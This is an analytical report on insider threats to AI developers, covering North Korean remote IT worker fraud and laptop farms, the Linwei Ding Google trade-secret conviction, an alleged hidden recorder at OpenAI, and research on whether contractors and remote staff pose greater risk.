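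Estimates of how many large companies have hired North Korean remote workers vary widely. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, said that nearly every security chief he had spoken to about the problem admitted to at least one hire. DTEX, which sells tools for monitoring insiders, found North Koreans working as full-time employees with privileged access at 7% of its customers. CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies* (2025) reports both findings. They may both be accurate, because security chiefs who discuss the problem with Mandiant are more likely than others to have had it, and DTEX counted a narrower group of workers.

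Official estimates of revenue also differ. A UN panel put it at $250 million to $600 million a year. The US Treasury said the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In 2025, the FBI estimated between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, an average of at most $200 million a year. The 10–15% that workers keep is far too small to explain the gap.

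According to court records, Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped workers get 309 jobs that brought in $17.1 million, or about $55,000 each. At that rate, it would take roughly 14,500 jobs to bring in the $800 million the Treasury estimates. If that estimate is right, CrowdStrike saw only a small part of the scheme.

In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 suspected laptop farms and seized about 137 laptops, or 6.5 per site. In October 2026 US authorities searched more than 40 sites in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per site, in a case involving more than 70 companies (Park 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*). The drop per site fits the FBI's observation that workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose less in a single raid.

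On 31 July 2026, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, issued a joint warning, which the FBI published as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The most useful part for employers is a list of warning signs, such as a payment account in someone else's name or an account that several people seem to use at different times of day. The governments also say that paying these workers may break the law in many countries. The alert gives no new count of workers or victims.

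Three days earlier, Todd Hemmen of the FBI had told a conference in Washington that the bureau had just found a North Korean remote worker doing work for the US federal government. He named neither the agency nor the job. News reports often call the person a contractor, but *"북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026) explains that Federal News Network inferred this because direct employees have to pass extensive background checks. It is a reasonable guess, partly because a Maryland man had earlier helped a North Korean in China work on a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. Whether the worker Hemmen described took any data was still unknown in mid-August, according to *ФБР стверджує, що північнокорейський віддалений ІТ-співробітник працював на урядове агентство США* (Сизов, 2026).

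### The AI architect who applied to Nisos

In June 2025 someone applied to Nisos for a remote job as lead AI architect, claiming to live in Florida and to have more than ten years' experience. Nisos had been investigating such fraud for clients since 2023, and its staff noticed several oddities before the interview. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* and *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describe the signs below, most of which an honest applicant could also have shown.

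| What Nisos noticed | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The CV repeated phrases from the job advertisement | The applicant used a chatbot to tailor it |
| The CV listed tools that did not exist at the time of the jobs | Careless dates or exaggeration |
| The email address was new and appeared in no past data breach | A separate address for job hunting |
| The phone number worked over the internet and could be registered from anywhere | A wish for privacy |
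| Three online CVs under the same name gave two universities and many different employers | Hard to find one, since all three were linked to one real person's addresses |

The interview on 24 June added stronger evidence. The applicant kept looking away from the camera, apparently at another screen. Nisos then pretended that a Hurricane George had just struck Florida and asked how it had affected the applicant's home. The applicant began with "How can I say?", looked at the other screen, and reported only minor rain and wind. Someone living in Florida would have known there had been no hurricane that week.

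Nisos continued with the hire to see what would happen. It used hidden trackers to trace the applicant's connection to Astrill, a VPN service popular in China and common among North Korean workers. The applicant asked for the laptop to be sent to an address that matched neither the one on the CV nor that of the Floridian whose identity had been stolen. Nisos sent a prepared laptop, and its camera showed a closet full of other machines. The network there had about 40 devices, 20 of which were part of the laptop farm.

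With law enforcement's help, Nisos watched the applicant's group for several months without the applicant realising. The group's 22 members submitted at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 job offers, or about two a week. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* puts the success rate at 0.35% of applications, but these numbers give about 0.05%. The applications led to interviews 13% of the time, and the 0.35% figure matches the share of those interviews that led to an offer.

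Few employers could repeat this investigation, and Nisos sells services of this kind. The early signs took little effort to check, though, and were much more informative in combination. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and that each warning sign appears in 80% of impostors and 10% of honest applicants. Rejecting everyone with one particular sign would turn away 8 impostors and 99 honest applicants. Rejecting only applicants with all of three independent signs would turn away about 5 impostors and one honest applicant, but miss the other 5 impostors.

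In practice, warning signs are not fully independent. Someone who has just moved to the country may have a new email address, an internet phone number and a VPN, all for legitimate reasons.

### How close the scheme has come to AI development

The clearest alleged theft from a company working on AI is described in charges the Justice Department announced in June 2025. Prosecutors alleged that between 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas got into a laptop and files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The intruder allegedly took technical data, some of it marked as controlled under ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology. The charges concerned the Wangs' network, which had placed workers at more than 100 US companies, and judges have since sent both men to prison. The department did not say whether the files described the AI itself, so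 the case is stronger evidence of access to controlled military data than to AI methods.

In a more recent case, someone used Kurrle's identity to get a job as a software engineer at a company in Ventura, California, working on a generative AI project for part of the US military. The company sent a laptop to Kurrle's home. On a video call to check that the engineer could legally work in the US, staff saw that the person did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. The company dismissed the person before any work on the military contract began, having paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding.

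The closest public case to a leading AI developer hiring a North Korean worker is at Amazon, which trains its own AI models. The impostor was a systems development contractor, according to ITPro, and there is no public sign that this person worked on Amazon's models. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they were increasingly seeking AI and machine-learning jobs.

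Google said in spring 2025 that it had seen North Korean applicants but had hired none. The lack of confirmed hires at the other leading developers is only weak reassurance, because victims rarely speak publicly, out of embarrassment and fear of penalties for breaking sanctions. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a security training company that admitted hiring an impostor itself, estimates he has spoken to executives at 50 to 75 companies that unknowingly hired North Koreans.

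An impostor would probably find it easier to get an ordinary contract job than a place on a research team. The group that Nisos studied sent out huge numbers of applications, mostly for developer and engineering posts. This approach suits common jobs better than the few posts that require a known research record. An impostor could also enter through a data supplier. Scale's former queue manager recalled no background checks on Remotasks, though rating chatbot answers might have paid too little for a worker who had to earn $10,000 a month.

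### Wages, theft and extortion

Most of these workers seem to want the salary. Nisos found that the group it studied focused on earning money from real jobs and avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might have found them out. A worker with that aim has good reason to do the job competently and avoid attracting attention.

Such a worker may still copy secrets. The FBI reports that North Korean workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most have to record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. They record on their own computers, sometimes several connections away from the employer's laptop, so the employer's software may not detect any files leaving. At an AI developer, a day of recordings could include training code, internal discussions and test results. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* reports that some workers also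 recorded their employers' internal meetings.

What happens to the recordings afterwards is less certain. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group said that some workers had used the same internet addresses as North Korea's military intelligence service and could easily hand over their access. Axios reports that the country's intelligence agency has a new AI research unit, Research Center 227. Michael Barnhart of DTEX has seen workers studying AI and drone manufacturing. The government therefore has a use for stolen AI methods and a way to get them, but no public evidence shows that it has obtained any from a leading developer.

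Deliberate theft is easier to establish when the target is money. According to a separate indictment, two workers who joined blockchain companies in about December 2020 and May 2021 waited until their employers trusted them with access to funds, then stole cryptocurrency worth about $915,000 in early 2022.

Extortion usually begins after the worker's job ends. IBTimes UK's *US Company Accidentally Hires North Korean For Remote Work* describes a contractor who downloaded a large amount of data, was fired for poor performance and then demanded money. In another case, Mandiant investigated a supposed break-in by an unknown hacker and found that the sample of stolen data matched what a suspected North Korean employee had taken six months earlier. Carmakal said in 2025 that extortion occurred in "a very small percentage of cases", and that he had not yet seen anyone publish the data. Closing a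 suspected worker's accounts before announcing the dismissal takes little effort and can reduce this risk.

### Identity checks and their costs

The eleven governments recommend in-person interviews and stricter checks of identity documents. Meeting the applicant would stop someone who can appear only through a face-swapping program, but it would be less useful against a helper who is willing to attend. Kurrle, for example, could have shown his own genuine documents in person. The governments also warn that workers now send stand-ins to face-to-face meetings.

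An in-person meeting is most useful if the employer takes a photograph and keeps comparing it with the person who joins video calls. The impostor then needs a helper who can attend every meeting. Nisos found one arrangement in which an American attended the meetings while the North Korean did the work, and they probably split the salary equally. The check would not have exposed that pair, but sharing the salary with a helper makes the fraud less profitable.

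An in-person check might require an honest applicant to make a long journey, lose a day's pay or get a visa. These checks are hardest on people who chose remote work because of a disability or caring duties. An employer can pay the fare or use a local identity-checking office, though the cost adds up for short jobs. Roughly 30,000 people work through Mercor in a week, and checking them all at $50 each would cost $1.5 million.

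Employers can find signs of fraud with little effort by comparing documents from different employees. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes three suspected North Koreans at one Australian organisation. Two had supplied passports issued a day apart in the same city, and the passports had been photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. Each document looked plausible by itself. A client can't make this comparison if an agency keeps all the documents and reports only that each worker passed the check.

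Checking a device's location does little against a laptop farm, because the laptop is where the worker claims to live. Checking what is plugged into it can reveal more. In an August 2026 case, Huntress found that a new employee's laptop had joined a home wireless network and, about four hours later, connected to a PiKVM, a device for controlling a computer remotely. A careful helper could probably choose equipment that looks to the laptop like an ordinary keyboard and screen.

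Amazon found an impostor through typing delays. The worker's commands took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Seattle, while commands sent from within the United States should have taken only tens of milliseconds. A slow home connection could cause a similar delay, and many honest employees use VPNs or work at night. It makes sense to follow up these signs with a video call or a second identity check before firing anyone.

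The FBI warns that aggressive measures carry "unusually high risks" of harming legitimate employees and shutting out qualified applicants. Lists of suspicious names are especially unfair because many of the names belong to victims of identity theft. The real Floridian whose name was used in the Nisos case might be turned down for a job because of it. Some recruiters instead ask applicants to insult Kim Jong-un. A researcher said in August 2025 that North Korean workers had learned to handle this, but in a video from April 2026 a suspected impostor ended the call when asked. Honest Korean applicants may reasonably resent the request.

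Employers can also apply least privilege to new workers, giving them only the access their work requires. Amir Landau of the security company CyberArk recommends this for all developers, with access that expires after a short time. Delaying sensitive access would have helped in some cases. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a company that dismissed a suspected operative within ten days of hiring them on 15 August 2025, but had already assigned them to work with sensitive customer-management data. Huntress identified another suspect 13 days after onboarding.

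A 30-day delay would have covered both. It would not have stopped the cryptocurrency thieves, who waited much longer, or the North Korean whom Nike paid for five months. The employer also loses useful work during the delay. An engineer on a permanent contract can spend the first month on less sensitive tasks, but a contractor hired for six weeks would have only 12 days left for sensitive ones.

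## Employees as the source of leaks: cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google did not find out until the end of December 2023. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. He is presumed innocent. Both men were direct employees based at their companies' offices, so their cases can be compared with the leaks through suppliers, contractors and remote workers.

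### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the trade secrets he took fell into seven categories. They covered Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and the machines Google builds around another company's graphics chips (GPUs), as well as a network card that moves data quickly between machines and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

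The seven categories did not include model weights, so Ding could not have run Google's Gemini with these files. But a company that wanted to train its own models could have learned from them how to build and manage the computers needed for training. Google hoped that some of the chip designs would give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and make it less dependent on Nvidia (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

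When prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, they alleged that he had stolen more than 500 files (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). They later raised the count to 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). They classed 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, as trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*).

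Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022. From 13 June, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company, although his contract barred him from outside work that competed with Google.

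### Nineteen months without detection

Google monitored certain data transfers to and from its network. Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. A PDF made this way is a new file that may contain nothing linking it to the original document, which probably helped him avoid detection. The volume was also modest, at 1,255 documents over the 346 days between his first and last uploads in that period, or fewer than four a day on average.

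Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding sent more files from China to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the files in his other account, and Google apparently did not yet search his older activity.

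Ding kept his access for another three weeks. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Closing his work account would not have prevented the download, because the files were already in his personal account.

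On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the uploads that had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
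| Only staff whose work required the secrets could open them | Ding's work gave him access |
| Employees signed a contract and a code of conduct and took security training | Ding signed both and broke them |
| A system monitored data transfers | Ding's copied notes evaded immediate detection |
| Staff scanned a badge to enter the building | A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him |
| Cameras covered most entrances | They exposed the colleague once investigators watched the recordings |
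| Google logged employees' file transfers | The history revealed the old uploads once investigators searched it |

Google's restrictions on who could open the files may have been too loose. Ding's job included making GPUs run efficiently, but he also took the internal specifications of Google's TPUs. Google had authorised him to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware, software and AI models. Stricter use of least privilege might have kept the TPU specifications from him, though an engineer whose software has to work across a whole data centre needs to know a good deal about what is in it.

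### The borrowed badge

Google's investigators watched recordings from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee scan Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague said that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from the office. The badge records therefore wrongly showed him in the building on the day he signed his statement for the investigator.

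Google automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to China, which gave Ding a practical reason to hide the trip. An "Impossible Location Signal" also alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether the badge scans set off this alert. A VPN that made Ding's connection appear to come from California could have prevented the alert, much as a laptop farm hides a North Korean worker's location.

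Ding had also spent almost five months in China, from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, in the middle of the period when he was copying files. He joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. It is unclear from the indictment whether Google knew about the stay, but it meant that his colleagues did not see him every day, even though he had an office job.

A colleague knew that Ding was away and helped him hide it, although people who favour office-based staff argue that colleagues notice when something is wrong. The colleague may have thought it was a harmless favour to someone who wanted a longer holiday, since there is no public sign that they knew about the theft. Google could have made the favour harder by requiring a fingerprint at the door, or by having a guard compare faces with badge photographs.

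### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. His lawyer had told the jurors that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*). The FBI called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

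Ding's espionage convictions were overturned in less than seven months. Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding planned in September and October 2023 to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese government, but he had finished the main uploads months before. Judge Vince Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer from those plans what Ding had intended in April.

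In June, Chhabria refused Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but put off ruling on intent (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

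That description should worry other developers. A disorganised thief took about 14,000 pages from Google, one of the world's largest technology companies. Google traced them only after he made two mistakes that a more careful employee could have avoided: he uploaded more files from China and promoted his start-up in public.

Ding could have received up to ten years in prison for each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s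 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and its origin, and concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier. The company referred the matter to the FBI and later dismissed the employee.

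The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which prosecutors say filmed him entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television.

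The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet and a similar recorder. When he collected the bag from lost property, he reported cash, a credit card and two earphones missing but did not mention the recorder, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

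Prosecutors also allege that he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacity and executives' calendars. They say someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about continuous recording, live listening and encryption, and that some of the questions included the device's unique network address. The address would be stronger evidence than the questions about rooms, since many employees need to find a meeting room.

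The device was the size of a thumb and sells for $13.99. An hour of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, takes up about 115 megabytes, so a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold more than 270 hours. A television's USB port can power the recorder, so it needs no battery. OpenAI's security team could not examine the device's memory card because its contents were encrypted.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what people said in the room, including discussions of unpublished research, products and dealings with governments.

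The engineer faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not accused him in court of stealing trade secrets, and the complaint did not explain how he might have wanted to use any recordings.

Judge Alex Tse first ordered the engineer held in jail because of a significant risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. In the motion for release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, or to support speculation that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny (2026), which cites CNBC.

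In early December, prosecutors asked to have him returned to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). His lawyer says he has followed every condition of his release and will not flee (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

### Three researchers who left OpenAI

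CBS News reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had parted with three researchers over sensitive information. A departure is harder to interpret than a conviction because an employer does not have to prove anything in court. "Sensitive information" could mean copied files or a conversation with a friend at another company. The phrase alone does not show that any of the three intended to harm OpenAI or that a competitor gained anything.

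### The limits OpenAI placed on its staff

OpenAI had reportedly tightened its employees' access well before these cases. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarises a Financial Times report that the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model and OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models.

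OpenAI's "information tenting" policy allowed only people cleared for a project to work on it or discuss it. While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model under the code name Strawberry, staff in shared parts of the office could talk about it only with others who had clearance. OpenAI also required fingerprint scans to enter some areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection. Its other systems could not connect to outside networks without explicit approval.

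The tents made work harder. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", and OpenAI later refined the policy. An all-or-nothing rule also conflicts with least privilege, because an engineer who needs one result from a project either goes without it or gets access to the whole project, including secrets unrelated to the task.

If 100 researchers can all discuss their work with one another, there are 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If the company divides them into four closed projects of 25, only 1,200 pairs remain (4 × 25 × 24 ÷ 2). A quarter as many people can then leak each secret, but about three quarters of the possible conversations are forbidden. Most of those conversations would never have happened anyway. The harm comes from losing the ones in which somebody would have recognised a problem that another team had already solved, and nobody can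 list these in advance.

Similar controls might have stopped Ding. If Google had blocked connections to outside services by default, he would have needed approval to upload his PDFs to a personal account. But Google sells cloud storage, and its engineers presumably have to connect to it all the time, so a block would have needed many exceptions. Keeping the design documents on offline computers would have been more secure, but engineers would have had to leave their normal workstations to look anything up.

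The same measures offer less protection against a hidden recorder. Keeping computers offline does not protect what people say aloud, and a device that records to a memory card needs no network connection. A fingerprint reader on the conference room door could have helped if the door locked every time. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter controls on employee access. The engineer already lacked permission to use the room, so OpenAI mainly needed a way to enforce that rule, along with regular searches for hidden devices.

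### What employment and an office changed

Both companies could act quickly once they suspected someone. Google locked Ding's laptop and collected it from his home on 4 January 2024. OpenAI gradually disabled the engineer's access while it investigated. A developer that suspects a supplier's contractor may instead have to wait for the supplier to act.

Both companies also got evidence from their offices that did not depend on computer logs. Without cameras, Google would have had only a badge record that wrongly placed Ding in California, and OpenAI would have had a recorder but no footage of anyone checking it. A contractor at home can record a meeting with a phone beside the laptop, and the employer cannot search the room afterwards.

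Employment also created opportunities to take information. Ding could read the designs because they were relevant to his job, and he kept his access after the first interview, perhaps because Google was inclined to believe a long-serving engineer. Whoever planted the recorder had to get into the building and reach the back of a television. A data worker logging in from another country could not have done that, though a cleaner or visiting technician might have.

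The controls mostly worked only after something had gone wrong. Google found the earlier uploads when it searched its logs on 29 December, and would have found them three weeks sooner had it searched on 8 December. The easiest improvement would be to review an employee's whole transfer history as soon as one suspicious upload appears, before accepting a signed promise that the files are gone.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

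One conviction and one unproven charge are too few to show how often employees steal. Suppose the charge is also proved and the two thefts occurred among 10,000 employees with sensitive access over five years, or 50,000 employee-years. If every theft became public, the rate would be one theft per 25,000 employees each year. If only one in 20 did, it would be one per 1,250. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public, and the headcount is invented because developers do not publish how many employees can access their secrets.

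Even if every theft came to light, two cases would be too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, because the count also depends on chance. Two cases would be compatible with an average of about 0.2 to 7 thefts over the same period, using the usual 95% range for rare, independent events.

The cases that reach court are also an unrepresentative sample of leaks. A case gets there only if the company detects the theft, reports it to the authorities and accepts that a trial may publicise its weaknesses. OpenAI's parting with the three researchers, for instance, would not appear in a count of convictions. An engineer who lives in California is also far easier to arrest than a freelancer abroad who used a borrowed account, so court records may overstate the risk from employees.

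## Whether outside and remote staff are riskier

One argument for reducing outsourcing, remote work and outside tools is that people who have less contact with an organisation's culture are more likely to act against its interests. There are too few known cases at AI developers to test this, but researchers have studied insiders in other industries for more than 20 years. Employees committed most of the detected insider crimes in their records, although the records do not show whether an individual contractor or remote worker is more dangerous than an office employee with the same access.

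### The steps in the argument

Those who consider outside and remote staff riskier argue that colleagues notice when someone is in trouble and report it, that shared habits discourage small abuses such as lending a badge, and that loyalty grows with years of fair treatment.

This reasoning is about loyalty, so it does not apply to outside tools such as software libraries. The tampered versions of LiteLLM were dangerous because many computers installed them automatically. Using fewer outside tools gives attackers fewer ways in, which is a good reason to limit them whatever the company's culture.

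People who argue that outside and remote staff are riskier have cited two works on insiders, a 2022 literature review from RAND and a 2016 study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected insider cases since 2001. RAND's review summarizes existing research and adds no new comparison of workers. The Carnegie Mellon researchers collected new data on whether employees feel their employer supports them, but did not compare contractors with employees, or people working at home with people in an office.

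### What colleagues notice and report

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that remote work makes it harder for colleagues to observe one another and weakens the bonds that make them look out for each other. Some evidence suggests that people close to an insider know what the insider is doing. An early study of financial companies by Carnegie Mellon and the US Secret Service, cited in Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles*, found that someone else knew at least part of the insider's plans or activities in 85% of the attacks on IT systems.

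But that figure includes friends and family, who might know regardless of where the insider worked. Only 27% of the perpetrators had attracted a supervisor's or co-worker's attention beforehand. Most people in finance presumably worked in offices then, so sharing a building with colleagues did not reliably help people notice who was about to commit a crime.

Colleagues can also help expose a crime after it has begun. Channel Insider reports on 191 incidents at financial companies in Carnegie Mellon's database. Non-technical means, such as a complaint from a co-worker or client, exposed 49% of them, audits exposed 41%, and software and system failures exposed about a tenth. Companies therefore have good reason to listen to people as well as buy monitoring tools. The figures are weaker evidence that working in an office is safer, because the 49% includes clients' complaints and auditors can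 examine accounts from anywhere.

Noticing a problem helps only if somebody acts on it. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes a subcontractor who worked as a systems administrator for a government agency. A technical supervisor raised concerns about the subcontractor's agitation and short temper, but apparently nobody followed them up. The subcontractor's employer then offered the subcontractor a full-time job, withdrew the offer after a failed drug test and dismissed the subcontractor on a Friday without telling the agency. Over the weekend the subcontractor logged in remotely through an unauthorised account created earlier, disabled a server and changed passwords. The attack took the agency's systems down for 12 hours and cost it $60,000.

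In another case from the same collection, an employer shut a worker out of its own building after a dispute, but the worker could still enter the client's energy management facility. The worker went there and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids. Both employers knew there was a problem, but the danger arose because each had to close the worker's access separately. Outsourcing can therefore add risk even if the outside worker is no less loyal than an employee. A contract that requires the supplier to report every dismissal immediately would directly address this risk.

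Close colleagues may also be reluctant to report one another because it feels like a betrayal. While Linwei Ding was in China, another Google employee hid his absence by scanning his badge as a favour. Someone who had never met Ding might have refused. Whether working side by side leads to more reports or more favours probably depends on what happens to people after a colleague raises a concern about them. If they usually get time off or help with a debt, colleagues have less reason to keep quiet.

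### Loyalty and fair treatment

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) examined three things that might give employees reason to act in their employer's interests: engagement with the job, good relationships with co-workers, and perceived organisational support. The last is an employee's belief that the organisation values their work, cares about them and treats them fairly.

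The researchers first used public information to rate three real incidents on a scale from −2 to +2. Perceived support was negative in all three, engagement in two and relationships with co-workers in one. To the researchers' surprise, two of the insiders had stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues while betraying their organisation. This is some evidence against the idea that friendship at work restrains misuse, but three cases are very few. The researchers had also chosen incidents caused by disgruntled insiders, so it is unsurprising that all three felt badly supported.

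They then surveyed people who ran or advised insider threat programmes, one from each organisation. Of the 25 who replied, 23 gave usable answers about misconduct, and only about five of these answered every question. Respondents estimated how well supported employees in their organisation felt and how often insiders committed computer-related theft or sabotage. On five-point scales, organisations that scored one point higher for support scored about one point lower for misconduct, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 2.71 points. The link with fairness alone was weaker, at about a third of a point.

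The same person supplied both estimates, so someone who disliked their employer may have rated it poorly on both. The respondents came through an information-sharing group and were not a random sample. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other organisations and do not show that better support causes less misconduct. Poor support could drive people to steal, but thefts may also lead a company to treat its staff with more suspicion.

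Their simulation of a company with about 1,000 employees produced about six incidents over 20 years. The number fell by half when the researchers halved the rate at which employees became dissatisfied and raised by half the rate at which they became satisfied again. This drop isn't further evidence, because the researchers had assumed that attackers come from among the disgruntled, so making fewer people disgruntled was bound to reduce attacks.

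Earlier research has found that employees who feel closer to their colleagues, or better supported by their organisation, tend to engage in less counterproductive behaviour at work. But the behaviour studied is much milder than stealing a trade secret, and someone who is planning to leave may withdraw from colleagues first. It is plausible that shared norms restrain serious theft, but the evidence is indirect.

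There is even less evidence that loyalty grows with time at a company. In their simulation, Moore and colleagues put satisfaction at about 55% across the whole workforce, based on a survey of US federal employees. They assumed that 90% of new employees were satisfied, which made the simulation fit. If that assumption is roughly right, many people become less satisfied after they arrive. The longer employees stay, the more they also tend to gain wider access and a better idea of which files are valuable. Ding had been at Google for about three years when he made his first upload.

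In *SoK*, Saddiqa and Ruohonen reviewed research on the psychology of insider threats and concluded that it was still underdeveloped and needed a stronger theoretical basis. A developer that redesigned its workforce around the cultural argument would be relying on fairly limited research.

### Contractors in Carnegie Mellon's records

Carnegie Mellon's case collection is the best public source on how often malicious insiders come from outside an organisation's own staff. *Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010) counted the cases that involved a "trusted business partner", meaning an outside person or firm with authorised access to an organisation's data or systems. Security Magazine summarises a later review of more than 800 cases, and the Software Engineering Institute published newer percentages in 2019.

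| Source | Cases | Share involving outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Weiland and colleagues | More than 300 | About 15%: 34 contractors or temporary staff and 11 employees of outsourced providers |
| Security Magazine, summarising a Carnegie Mellon review | More than 800 | 15%: contractors, subcontractors and business partners |
| Software Engineering Institute | Not stated | 20%; another 7% unknown |

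The three counts draw on the same growing collection of incidents, so they are not independent evidence. The collection now holds more than 3,000 incidents, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The outsiders' share may have risen to 20% because companies were outsourcing more work, the researchers changed their categories, or they happened to find more cases involving outsiders.

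Managers have tended to rate outsiders as a much greater risk than these records suggest. Weiland and colleagues mention a survey in which senior executives called contractors and temporary staff the greatest internal risk. Security Magazine's *Contractors/Freelancers Cause of Most Workforce Related Security Incidents* (2019) reports on a survey of businesses that reached the conclusion in the article's title. The executives' view and the records could both be accurate if the executives meant the risk per contractor, or if they included careless mistakes, since Carnegie Mellon's figures count only deliberate misconduct.

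The kind of harm outsiders caused depended heavily on their access. Among contractors and temporary staff in technical jobs, 74% of cases involved sabotage. Employees of outsourced providers mostly committed fraud, often by approving false claims or payments, and none committed sabotage. Weiland and colleagues suggest that these workers usually lacked the access to damage a client's systems. A data worker who can open only a grading guide is similarly limited, even if they feel little loyalty to the developer.

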